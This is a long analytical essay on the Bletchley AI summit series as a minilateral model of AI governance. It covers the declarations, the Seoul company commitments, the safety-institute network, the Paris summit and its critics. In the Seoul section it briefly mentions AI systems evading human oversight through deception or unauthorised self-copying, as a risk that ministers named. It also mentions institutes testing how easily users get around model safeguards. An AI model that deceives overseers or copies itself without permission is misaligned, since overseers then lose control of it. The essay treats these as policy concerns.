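# The Bletchley summit process as a minilateral model of international AI governance

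## The summits, the safety institutes and the idea of minilateral cooperation

The Bletchley summit process comprises a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and a network of national AI safety institutes that grew out of the first two meetings. Some governance scholars and think tanks argue that the summits and institutes can build an informal safety regime for advanced AI without a treaty. Such a regime would consist of shared norms, procedures and expectations that guide states and companies but do not legally bind them.

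"Advanced AI" here means systems that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, which the summit documents mostly call "frontier AI". After Bletchley, the summits were held in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in 2026, with Geneva to follow in June 2027. Most of the model's defenders don't call it minilateral. *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024), from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses "Bletchley Park process", and other authors prefer "AI Summit series". "Minilateral" is a term from international relations, and the summits only partly meet its stricter definition.

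### Minilateral, informal, formal

*The New "New Multilateralism"* (Patrick, 2015) credits the political scientist Miles Kahler with coining "minilateralism" in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím with later popularising it. *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (Kahler, 1992) described multilateralism, by contrast, as international governance of the "many". Postwar institutions such as the International Monetary Fund had requirements for joining, but these were low enough that poorer and weaker states could hope to meet them.

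Naím (2009), in *Minilateralism*, argued that multilateral cooperation had stopped working. At that point the last big trade agreement dated from 1994 and the last significant nonproliferation agreement from 1995. He proposed inviting only the "smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a given problem, which he called the magic number. It was about 20 for trade, because the G20 countries made up 85 percent of the world economy, and about 20 for climate change, because the top 20 polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gases. For nuclear proliferation he put it at 21, enough to include the recognised nuclear powers, the unrecognised ones and several other states that care about the issue. Naím expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic, and answered that any country willing to accept the founding group's rules should be able to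 join later.

Under Naím's definition, a state belongs in the group because of its share of the problem, whether or not the other members like it. Later usage is looser. Patrick writes of groupings of the "interested, capable, or like-minded", and Allen and Yuen (2026) of small ad hoc groups that offer flexibility, speed and a greater sense of common purpose. A group of like-minded states can meet the looser definition but not Naím's, as an AI group without China would. Patrick welcomes the trend on balance, but cautions that there is little concrete evidence that ad hoc groups deliver better results than formal bodies, and that they may benefit their members instead of producing public goods.

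How many states cooperate is a separate matter from how they bind themselves. The standard account of the latter is by the political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal. Their *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020) defines an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of three or more states, with explicitly shared expectations but no treaty, and with recurrent meetings but no secretariat. One of its examples is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. The initiative has no legal status or headquarters, and each government decides case by case whether to take part in an exercise, yet its membership has grown sevenfold. Of the 149 informal organisations in the paper's data set, 32 percent deal with security, compared with 4 percent of formal organisations. *Soft Pooling*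 (2024), a later book chapter on the same kind of body, adds that the member governments make decisions collectively but accept no legal obligation and give the body no authority to act on its own.

A treaty body, at the other end of the range, is a standing organisation that states create by binding agreement and give powers such as inspection or rule-making. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the usual example. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no authority above them. AI governance was already a regime complex before Bletchley, with work under way at the G7, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and several UN bodies. The summit series added another forum without replacing any of these.

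### Bletchley, November 2023

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023): ministers and heads of government, company executives, academics and representatives of civil society. On the first day the governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The official text, in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries and the European Union. The United States and China are both on it, as are India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand joined in October 2024. (Other counts circulate. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, give 27 countries in attendance, perhaps because they leave out the host.)

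In the declaration, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies", which might differ from country to country. The text contains no limits on models, no deadlines beyond a further meeting in 2024 and no means of checking what anyone does.

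The more concrete promise came a day after the declaration, on 2 November, when a smaller group of countries and companies building advanced AI agreed that governments would test the next generation of models before release. Commentators sometimes treat this agreement as part of the declaration. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the declaration as a call on developers to submit their models for testing, but the signatories had only affirmed that developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. The difference matters for China's role because, by CSIS's account, the hosts of both early summits invited China only to the ministerial meeting, which would put it outside the leaders' session that produced the testing plan.

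Participants also raised stronger measures but put them off to later summits. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, and one proposal was to presume models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe. So from the start, at least some participants thought voluntary commitments might be a first stage.

Both Britain and the United States used the week to announce an AI safety institute, the first two of their kind.

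### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, which produced four texts in two days. Secondary accounts often confuse these texts, so it helps to compare the official lists.

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand since October 2024 | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No |
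| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | The same 10 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies; 20 since February 2025 | One Chinese company; three since February 2025 |

Ten countries were behind the first two Seoul texts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). In the Seoul Declaration, their leaders made innovation and inclusivity goals of the summit series alongside safety. In the annexed Statement of Intent, they committed to making their technical methods for studying AI safety compatible and, where appropriate, to sharing information about models and building tests together.

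China signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Declaration, and Brookings suggested that Beijing might be reluctant to endorse rules it saw as Western-centric. That may be right, but the Seoul Declaration is weak evidence for it, because it came out of the leaders' session and most of the other Bletchley signatories did not sign it either. China's absence from the Ministerial Statement is stronger evidence. Chinese officials attended in person and joined the safety discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, and 27 other countries signed. Brazil, China and Ireland were the only Bletchley signatories that did not sign the statement, while Mexico and New Zealand joined as new signatories.

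In the Ministerial Statement, governments also addressed risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a government or company declares intolerable unless someone reduces them. Ministers named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: meaningful help to non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, and evasion of human oversight, for example by deception or by a system copying itself without permission. The UK government announced the outcome as an agreement to develop shared thresholds, but the statement's wording is more cautious. Ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies and researchers on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition" of having proposals ready before Paris.

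The companies promised more, in eight numbered undertakings that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. The first five are the most substantial. In rough summary, a company assesses the risks of a model across its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds for severe risk, explains how it chose them and gives examples of what would count as intolerable. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk under those thresholds, and the steps it will take if a model reaches one. It keeps improving its ability to do all this. The other three undertakings cover internal accountability and openness to the public and to governments. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework, its account of how it will measure and limit severe risks, before the Paris summit.

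The strongest commitment is in the fourth undertaking, which says that a company that cannot bring the risk below its threshold commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Brookings summarised this as a promise not to deploy models that exceed the thresholds, which leaves out the commitment not to develop them. The summary is also stricter than the text, which counts only the risk that remains after safeguards. A company may therefore release a model with dangerous capabilities if it judges its safeguards good enough. It makes that judgement against a threshold it wrote itself. Its home government gives input "as appropriate".

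Brookings also found the Seoul commitments less specific than the promises the White House had earlier obtained from AI companies, citing red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and watermarks on AI-generated content. The Seoul signatories did promise red-teaming and tools to help users recognise AI-generated audio and video, but only in a single list of current good practices. Brookings did consider the thresholds new; neither the White House promises nor the OECD's code of conduct contained them.

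Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Mistral AI from France; Samsung and Naver from South Korea; G42 from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic AI and two more Chinese firms, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined days before the Paris summit.

### The institutes and the Network

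An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, examined the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three have technical staff, a mandate confined to safety, and no regulatory powers. Their main work is testing. The British institute has tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, provide expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that someone could misuse, or carry out sequences of actions on their own, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. The institutes also do research, help to write technical standards and work with their counterparts abroad.

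Such an institute can't license a model, fine its maker or hold up a release, and it relies on agreements with companies for access to unreleased models. Seven leading developers promised the British institute access for pre-deployment testing in 2023, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, and the American institute later signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Araujo and colleagues think government status has probably helped in these negotiations, since a company that refuses risks provoking firmer rules. They also report concerns that closeness to industry could compromise the institutes' impartiality. The institutes' capacity also varied. By October 2024 only the British institute had published significant work on concrete tests, and the Japanese one had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The EU's AI Office is an exception because it does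 an institute's work and also regulates the whole European AI market.

At Bletchley the governments resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on AI safety. Six months later the eleven signatories of the Statement of Intent spoke of a network "among key partners", which better describes what followed. In November 2024 the United States convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Germany and Italy signed the Statement of Intent but have no seats separate from the EU's, while Kenya has a seat although it did not sign. China does not belong, and at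 the time it had no obvious body to send. The "Chinese AI Safety Network", which some analysts treated as an equivalent, appeared to Araujo and colleagues to have relatively little government involvement.

### Which of these is minilateral?

The process has three circles of participants, and the term "minilateral" fits some better than others. The Bletchley circle includes the two states that matter most, and it let New Zealand sign late, in keeping with Naím's idea that such groups should be open to new members. With 28 governments, it is not much larger than his groups of 20 or 21. But its membership doesn't follow his rule of choosing the fewest countries that could have the most effect, in this case on the safety of advanced AI. That rule would not have led to Chile, Rwanda and Ukraine. Bletchley looks more like a small, invitation-only multilateral conference.

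The Network, with ten members, comes closest to the minilateral model. It is small and has a defined task, so it clearly qualifies under the looser definition of Patrick or of Allen and Yuen. Whether it meets Naím's test depends on what problem it exists to solve. Ten members may be more than enough to work out how to test models well and in compatible ways, since CSIS estimates that the United States and Britain together hosted the vast majority of leading laboratories in 2023. But if the Network is meant to address severe risk from advanced AI wherever it is built, it lacks a necessary member, China.

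The third circle is made up of companies rather than states, so it can't be minilateral in any of these senses. But it reaches Chinese developers, which the Network doesn't.

The summit series fits Vabulas and Snidal's definition of an informal intergovernmental organisation fairly well, since it has declarations, rotating hosts and no secretariat. The network of safety institutes does not fit the definition on its own, because Vabulas and Snidal exclude lower-level networks of officials who deal mainly with technical questions and cannot make broad political commitments for their states. The network therefore needs the summits, or something like them, to turn its findings into policy that governments have agreed on.

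Who attends the summits therefore matters, and the common description of the series as "leader-level" needs some qualification. The leaders' session at Seoul took place by video link, and Brookings noted that most countries sent ministers to the summit. Ministers meet Vabulas and Snidal's standard, which requires only that a delegate have the authority to commit the state. But the two Seoul texts that carry the names of world leaders have eleven signatories between them, and it was ministers who made the broader agreement.

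## The case for a safety regime built from summits and institutes

In the spring of 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for the most powerful AI systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea. Within a year, the search for a single body of this kind had faded, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Supporters of the summit model therefore look to regular summits and a network of testing institutes, which they think can do part of a treaty body's job and do it sooner.

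Several papers, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, each make part of the argument. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A small group of capable states can agree where a universal body would stall.
2. If the group meets regularly, each meeting becomes a deadline for promises made at the last one.
3. Safety institutes develop common ways to measure risk, so that governments can test whether companies are following a vague norm.
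4. Companies take part, and they control the technology.
5. Governments can later write the voluntary norms into domestic law.

The premises depend on one another. A deadline achieves little if nobody can tell whether a company has met it, and a company that fails the test can carry on as before if no government ever legislates.

### Small groups and regular deadlines

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case. Thirty authors wrote the policy memo shortly before the Paris summit, and they did not have to agree with every recommendation. One of the primary authors, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on Bletchley and negotiated for Britain at Seoul, so the memo's praise for those summits is partly his view of his own work. Duncan Snidal, who co-wrote the definition of informal organisations that the summit series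 roughly fits, also contributed.

They argue that a universal summit would be more inclusive but would lose focus and struggle to reach agreement, while a smaller group of states with significant AI capabilities could agree on something concrete. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, add that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States may be enough to reduce the key risks, because so few places can develop or regulate advanced AI.

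The best evidence that small groups move faster comes from the G7. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the G7 took up AI in 2016, before most national governments had. The G7 passed a project to the OECD that led to the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which the G20 then drew on. In 2023 the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and by early 2025 a further 49 governments had joined a group supporting it.

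But this is evidence for a different kind of small group. Kerry and colleagues attribute the G7's agility to its members being motivated and relatively like-minded, and they expect only narrow common ground once more countries join. A group chosen for its members' capabilities has to include China, so the G7's record is little evidence of how fast the United States and China could agree. Roberts and colleagues note that even the G7's members disagreed over what kinds of international instrument to develop.

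The main example of the deadline effect is the promise companies made at Seoul to publish safety frameworks before Paris. Velasco and colleagues think the regular schedule of summits was essential in turning early discussions into firm commitments. That is plausible, though they had only two summits to judge from. They also worry that with a summit every six months or so and no permanent staff, hosts could run short of preparation time and the meetings could become repetitive.

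### Measurement

The Seoul Statement of Intent founded the Network to accelerate "the advancement of the science of AI safety", according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo explain how that science could make a political promise effective. They wrote the paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, just before the Network's first meeting in November 2024.

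At that point there was little consensus on what a company's safety framework had to contain. The institutes could test whether a given safeguard reduces a given risk, agree on what a complete safety process looks like, and develop ways to verify that a company does what it promises in its framework. Governments could then tell a substantive framework from a superficial one. If they later legislated, they could also start from a common standard, which would keep national rules from diverging.

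Adan and colleagues acknowledge that, in late 2024, evaluators could not adequately assess whether a system might act autonomously in unexpected ways, or say with confidence how far test results would hold in the real world. They also leave the question of how much risk is acceptable out of the Network's remit, because they consider it more a matter of values than of evidence.

Brookings, by contrast, holds that a network of institutes can improve safety only if there is agreement on risk thresholds and on how to test. The two positions are compatible only if someone other than the institutes sets the thresholds. In this model that has to be the summits, but at Seoul ministers only planned to work on them. Until the thresholds are set, the institutes can measure a model's capabilities but can't determine whether it has passed.

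### Companies at the table

According to Kerry and colleagues, the White House obtained voluntary promises from the major developers in 2023 without a summit, and those promises became the basis of the G7's code of conduct. So Velasco seems to go too far in *The AI Summit Series* by arguing that the Seoul commitments "simply could not have occurred" in a forum built around states, such as the G7 or G20.

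Seoul added geographical range. Velasco and colleagues call the agreement there the first genuinely global one among such a wide spread of advanced AI companies. The most interesting signatory is the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. Brookings thought that Beijing had probably approved its participation to test what would happen if it let leading Chinese firms sign texts that the government itself was reluctant to endorse.

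Taking part in the summits also gives companies influence over the agenda. Roberts and colleagues believe that large technology companies had been steering attention away from the harms their products already cause and towards more speculative ones, and that they succeeded in framing the Bletchley summit this way. Supporters of the summits would reply that severe future risks deserve their own forum, whoever first pressed for one. Even so, the companies' influence remains a concern because they help write the norms that will bind them if those norms become law.

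### From voluntary norms to law

The Carnegie Endowment expects AI governance to rest at first on non-binding declarations and norms. International organisations can gradually adopt these, and some may eventually become binding. Its most encouraging precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. The task force is an informal arrangement, but it sets standards, monitors how well each country's laws meet them and publicly classifies countries as cooperating or not. Banks then reduce their dealings with the blacklisted countries. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council have since accepted these standards, which a small club first set.

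The task force's informal standards had real effects because it published a list and banks acted on it. The summit series has no such list. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that an AI equivalent could rate countries to discourage companies from investing where standards are low. But it warns that companies may favour countries with lax rules, in which case a low rating might attract them.

A more direct route is for legislators to borrow from the voluntary texts, and Velasco and colleagues cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as an initiative that has built on the summit commitments. The prospects were less certain in the United States, home to most of the leading developers. Brookings noted that California's governor had just vetoed a bill on the safety of the largest models, and thought American legislation would probably affect whether the voluntary commitments became "something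 more binding".

In the autumn of 2024, Brookings called the Bletchley summit process a potential building block for global cooperation, but also "somewhat fragile". Its attraction was speed, because institutes that work together and meet regularly can revise their methods as models change, whereas expert reports modelled on those of the UN's climate panel would struggle to keep pace with AI. The process had also survived a change of government in Britain. But nobody knew how a second Trump administration would regard it, or whether such an administration would accept China's participation. This uncertainty weakens several parts of the case for a regime built from summits and institutes, because the United States matters to the small group of countries, to the testing and to any eventual law.

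### A design for the summits

Velasco and colleagues give three reasons for the success of the first two summits: the summits filled a gap left by broader forums, took place regularly without any formal structure, and prompted governments and companies to act. On the last point, they say the summits gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence, but offer no evidence for this. They propose replacing the improvised arrangements with firmer ones.

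| | Practice before Paris | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | The host decides | A core group for the governance of advanced AI (track 1) and a wider group for AI in the public interest (track 2) |
| Agenda | The host decides | A committee of core members for track 1; the host for track 2 |
| Choice of host | No set procedure | Core members bid and vote two years ahead, with rotation between regions |
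| Continuity | No secretariat | A "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, with a small continuing staff |
| Frequency | Roughly every six months | Every year, with an interim meeting of the core group |

The core group could have sixteen members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The suggested criteria for membership include a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over leading developers, its concentration of experts and its regulation. Leading companies would attend, perhaps as observers.

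These sixteen states are the eleven signatories of the Seoul Declaration plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The design chooses states largely by how much they matter to the problem, which brings it closer to Naím's idea of minilateral cooperation than anything the summits have done. The biggest change is that China, which apparently took no part in the leaders' session at Bletchley, would belong to the inner group.

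The list fits less well with the proposed rules for hosting. It contains no African or Latin American country, and only core members could bid, so hosting would never rotate to either region. Switzerland, which is to host the Geneva summit in 2027, would not qualify either. The paper does say that the group should review its criteria periodically.

They keep the secretariat small partly because of trust. A formal secretariat would need a host, and the OECD, an obvious candidate, does not include China. They also point out that states usually found an organisation first and its secretariat then convenes summits, whereas here the summits came first and might lead to an organisation. Even a small permanent staff would make the arrangement less like the informal type that Snidal had earlier helped to define.

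The core group would meet between the yearly summits to review technical progress, discuss an interim report on the state of the science and prepare for the next summit. This would let the group respond to new developments without asking heads of government to travel twice a year.

In her own shorter article, Velasco argues that the summit series should invite companies and civil society, focus mainly on advanced AI, and align its agenda closely with the work of the safety institutes. That alignment is in tension with the plan to bring China into the core group. In the joint memo, Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the Network, China and others outside it might feel excluded and disengage. To avoid this, either the summits would have to keep some distance from the institutes or the Network would have to include China.

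### A design for the Network

Adan and colleagues suggest how it could do so. In late 2024 the Network had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions, and they propose three tiers:

- Core members, which have a safety institute or an equivalent body, vote on decisions, lead working groups and have access to everything the Network shares.
- Associate members join working groups and see selected material, but do not vote. This tier is for countries whose safety work is just beginning, and for those that core members hesitate to work with closely.
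- Observers, such as companies, universities and international organisations, contribute expertise to particular projects.

China could become an associate member. If the United States would not accept that, individual Chinese institutions could join as observers. One candidate is the Shanghai AI Lab, which has built widely used tools for evaluating models. The Network could start such partners on short projects to limit the damage if a collaboration failed. The United States and Britain would probably hold the permanent posts in a small secretariat, with one to three other core members rotating through it.

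Companies would be only observers, and the Network could require them to honour their White House and Seoul promises first. This would attach a modest sanction to promises that otherwise have none. Adan and colleagues advise against asking companies to give the whole Network access to unreleased models, because the information is too sensitive to share so widely. Companies probably share it with the American and British governments because they are based in those countries and feel pressure from them, and the Network has no comparable leverage. "Shared measurement" would therefore mean common methods, software and definitions, along with some test results, while one or two governments did most of the testing before release.

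### How much the regime-complex argument helps

Other scholars also reject a central AI agency and would rather strengthen a regime complex. The Carnegie Endowment argues that AI governance has to advance on several fronts at once, that these fronts need different members, and that treaties take too long. Roberts and colleagues think the nuclear analogy is misleading, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to nuclear material and there is no consensus about its danger. They prefer the example of climate policy, where the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen conference led governments to rely less on a central bargain and more on action at many levels. Kerry and colleagues take as their model the internet, whose many hubs and routes keep it working when one of them fails.

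All this supports the view that states can make progress without a treaty body, but it is much weaker evidence that the summits are the right substitute. Roberts and colleagues generally preferred to improve existing institutions before adding new ones, and the summits and institutes were new. They doubted that Britain's institute could become the recognised centre of expertise, because Britain had founded it unilaterally and other countries had given it a lukewarm reception. They suggested the OECD as a stopgap for advice on AI's economic and social effects.

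The Carnegie Endowment is more favorable on one point, calling Britain's decision to invite China to Bletchley prudent because dissatisfied powers can set up rival forums and a club of Western democracies might provoke one. Kerry and colleagues rank the safety work that came out of Bletchley as the most concretely advanced of the newer initiatives, but they treat it as one part of a large network. Their case for networks rests on redundancy, so anyone who fully accepts it has little reason to worry if one part, such as the summits, lapses.

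The argument for having many institutions supports these summits in particular only if no other major forum concentrates on advanced AI. The G7 is a partial counterexample, because its code of conduct is addressed to developers of advanced systems, and by 2024 the OECD had developed a way for companies to report on how they apply it. Supporters can still make the narrower claim that the summits bring China, which is outside the G7, into discussions of advanced AI. This holds as long as China attends and the agenda stays on advanced AI.

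*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 student research report by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues for the Geneva Graduate Institute, defends informality more modestly. It presents informal diplomacy in general as a bridge to binding rules and explicitly not as a substitute for them. The experts surveyed saw the best prospects for cooperation in capacity building, incident reporting and shared classifications of risk, and the worst in sharing computing power or details of advanced models. This matches the division that Adan and colleagues draw between methods and access.

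The general survey had only 17 respondents, so it is suggestive at most. They trusted companies least of the actors they rated. One complaint from the interviews was that companies send policy staff to such meetings instead of the engineers who build the systems. Among Latin American respondents, 44 percent rated the effectiveness of informal mechanisms at 1 or 2 out of 5. Latin America has no regional framework for AI, and informal talks may seem less adequate where there is little formal cooperation to follow them.

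### The host's freedom

The model's supporters identify a problem in its foundations. A government that can shape a summit around its own interests has a reason to invest in it, and Velasco and colleagues think this freedom helped to secure high-level commitment. When a leader's prestige is at stake, the officials who negotiate on that leader's behalf can use the summit's visibility to extract promises from others. (The authors allow that the credit may belong instead to the determination of particular leaders, including those of Britain and France.)

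The same freedom lets a host change a summit's focus. By early 2025, Velasco and colleagues had observed that each summit's main focus largely followed the host's national priorities. Velasco also saw the scope widening from one summit to the next, with safety only part of one of the five workstreams planned for Paris. She feared that busy senior figures would stop coming to a summit that resembled all the others.

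The two tracks are an attempt at a bargain in which the core group keeps control of the discussion of advanced AI and the host decides the rest. But under the proposal hosts would still "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host with little interest in advanced AI could let that track end without a result. Removing this authority would protect the discussion of advanced AI, but fewer governments might then want to host or send their leaders. Velasco and colleagues concede that keeping governments committed will matter more than any specific institutional design.

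## The Paris summit and the objections to the model

France used its freedom as host to change the focus of the third summit. It named the meeting the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* lists the main themes as innovation and investment, culture, environmental sustainability and wider access to AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, then announced €200 billion for AI in Europe, including €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged.

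Most of the discussion of safety took place away from the main venue. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, recalls in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations hastily arranged presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment launched at Bletchley, was discussed in a back room. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and the programme had no session on the frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. CSIS gives a less bleak account, counting around 100 side events over ten days, some of them on loss of human control. But the case for regular summits depends on political leaders being present when promises fall due, and most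 of the leaders in Paris were in a different building from the safety discussions.

US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety" but to talk about "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He said excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He asked for international regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it, so he did not reject international rules altogether.

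The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final statement with a list of its first 60 signatories: 58 countries, including China and India, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. In the statement's only paragraph on safety, they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The statement contains nothing on risk thresholds, although ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for them ready before Paris. Six of the 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration are not on the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

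Britain and the United States seem to have had nearly opposite reasons for not signing. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. BusinessCloud reported that Downing Street denied following the American lead. The American government gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette, though CSIS heard that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the Times that Washington had wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If that is right, the organisers met only the first demand, because the final text covers the other two subjects.

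A month earlier, Dennis, Clifford and three colleagues at GovAI, a British research organisation, had proposed three tests for Paris in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*: a secure future for the series, senior engagement from both the United States and China, and visible progress on earlier promises. Both countries took part, but only China signed the summit statement. Progress on the earlier promises was not covered on the main stage. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

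### The defence of a broader agenda

The organisers changed the subject deliberately and considered the change overdue. In *Bending AI development towards shared progress*, Anne Bouverot (2025), Macron's envoy for the summit, wrote that AI matters to everyone who does not want a handful of technology giants to lead the revolution alone. She had found on her travels that countries wanted to develop AI themselves, not just buy it. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who co-chaired the summit, told delegates that governance also meant ensuring access, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest.

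This is partly an argument about attendance. A government with no advanced AI developer at home has little reason to send its leader to a meeting about how other countries test their models. Dennis and colleagues, who wanted the series to concentrate on safety, conceded that a wider agenda could bring in emerging powers such as India. (The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed Paris for a quite different reason, that Vance had rejected precautionary regulation. That does little for Bouverot's case.)

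Critics can reply that other forums already dealt with access. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes Bletchley as complementing work on benefits and wider social issues at the UN, the OECD and the G20. Paris also did little for access. Founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI, and the signatories backed observatories on energy use and jobs. But in *AI Action Summit*, the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC called the measures vague and saw no real commitment to the Global South.

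The case for breadth justifies adding access to the agenda, which the two-track design of Velasco and colleagues would also do, but it doesn't explain why discussions of safety had to move to hotels. Bouverot's article suggests another motive, since she also called the summit a unique opportunity for France to showcase its AI industry and announce new investments.

### Safety without the summits

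Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the summits should no longer deal with safety. He thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back to Bletchley's goals, or to seek an agenda that combined faster AI development, extreme risks, diversity and social harms. Combining them would confuse issues that are easier to understand separately, set their advocates against one another and produce watered-down texts.

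He proposed narrower channels instead. The British and American institutes would test advanced models before release and help companies strengthen their safety frameworks. Once that work was better developed, they could bring in allied countries, perhaps through the Network. States on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help the two sides reach a common understanding of the risks. Cooperation with China might begin with the threat from criminals and other non-state actors, because China, the United States and Britain all have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any such group. The three countries might then share ways of securing models against theft and misuse, and these methods could later become global standards.

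The plan also depends on the United States, without which no agreement on advanced AI is realistic. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to accept a narrow focus on a few very capable models more readily than regulation across society. The reasons reported for the two refusals in Paris fit that expectation fairly well. Britain wanted more about security, and most of what reportedly annoyed the Americans would not appear in a security agreement.

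His proposal keeps the institutes and drops the summits. It would preserve the small group of capable states, the shared methods of measurement and the companies' cooperation, but remove the regular public deadlines and the forum where governments were supposed to decide how much risk is acceptable. The institutes cannot make that decision for them. The United States and Britain could settle it between themselves, but a wider group would need some political forum, whether or not it was called a summit.

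China is the other difficulty. Dennis and colleagues considered the summit series the only international AI forum outside the UN in which China saw itself as a founding member. Using Singapore as an intermediary would connect China less closely than direct participation.

Campos and Touzet preferred to save the political forum. They favoured two-track summits and, if those failed, a new forum modelled on the early nuclear conferences, above all Geneva in 1955. Scientists and officials met there to share knowledge about civilian nuclear power, and the meeting helped start an international discussion of nuclear safety during the Cold War. The precedent also gives some support to the French organisers, because the promise of benefits brought rivals together. But unlike Paris, which sidelined the scientists behind the safety report, Geneva put technical experts at the centre.

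### Waiting for a crisis

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht doubts that any forum would have worked. He distinguishes *a priori* agreements, made before powerful AI arrives, from *a posteriori* agreements, made in response to some event. He thinks meaningful *a priori* agreements are nearly impossible, for three reasons.

The first objection concerns incentives. The United States could regulate its own developers through state or federal law, so it needs little from other countries on AI governance. It would also distrust any process led by China. Verification would be a serious drawback for both powers, since inspectors might need access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to confidential training methods. Middle powers have little leverage, and the United States and China may see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

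Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht's evidence is the American "diffusion framework", which sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. It put India in the second tier and split the European Union between tiers. Leicht argues that these governments would have bargained hard over their places if they had understood what was at stake, but that they barely did.

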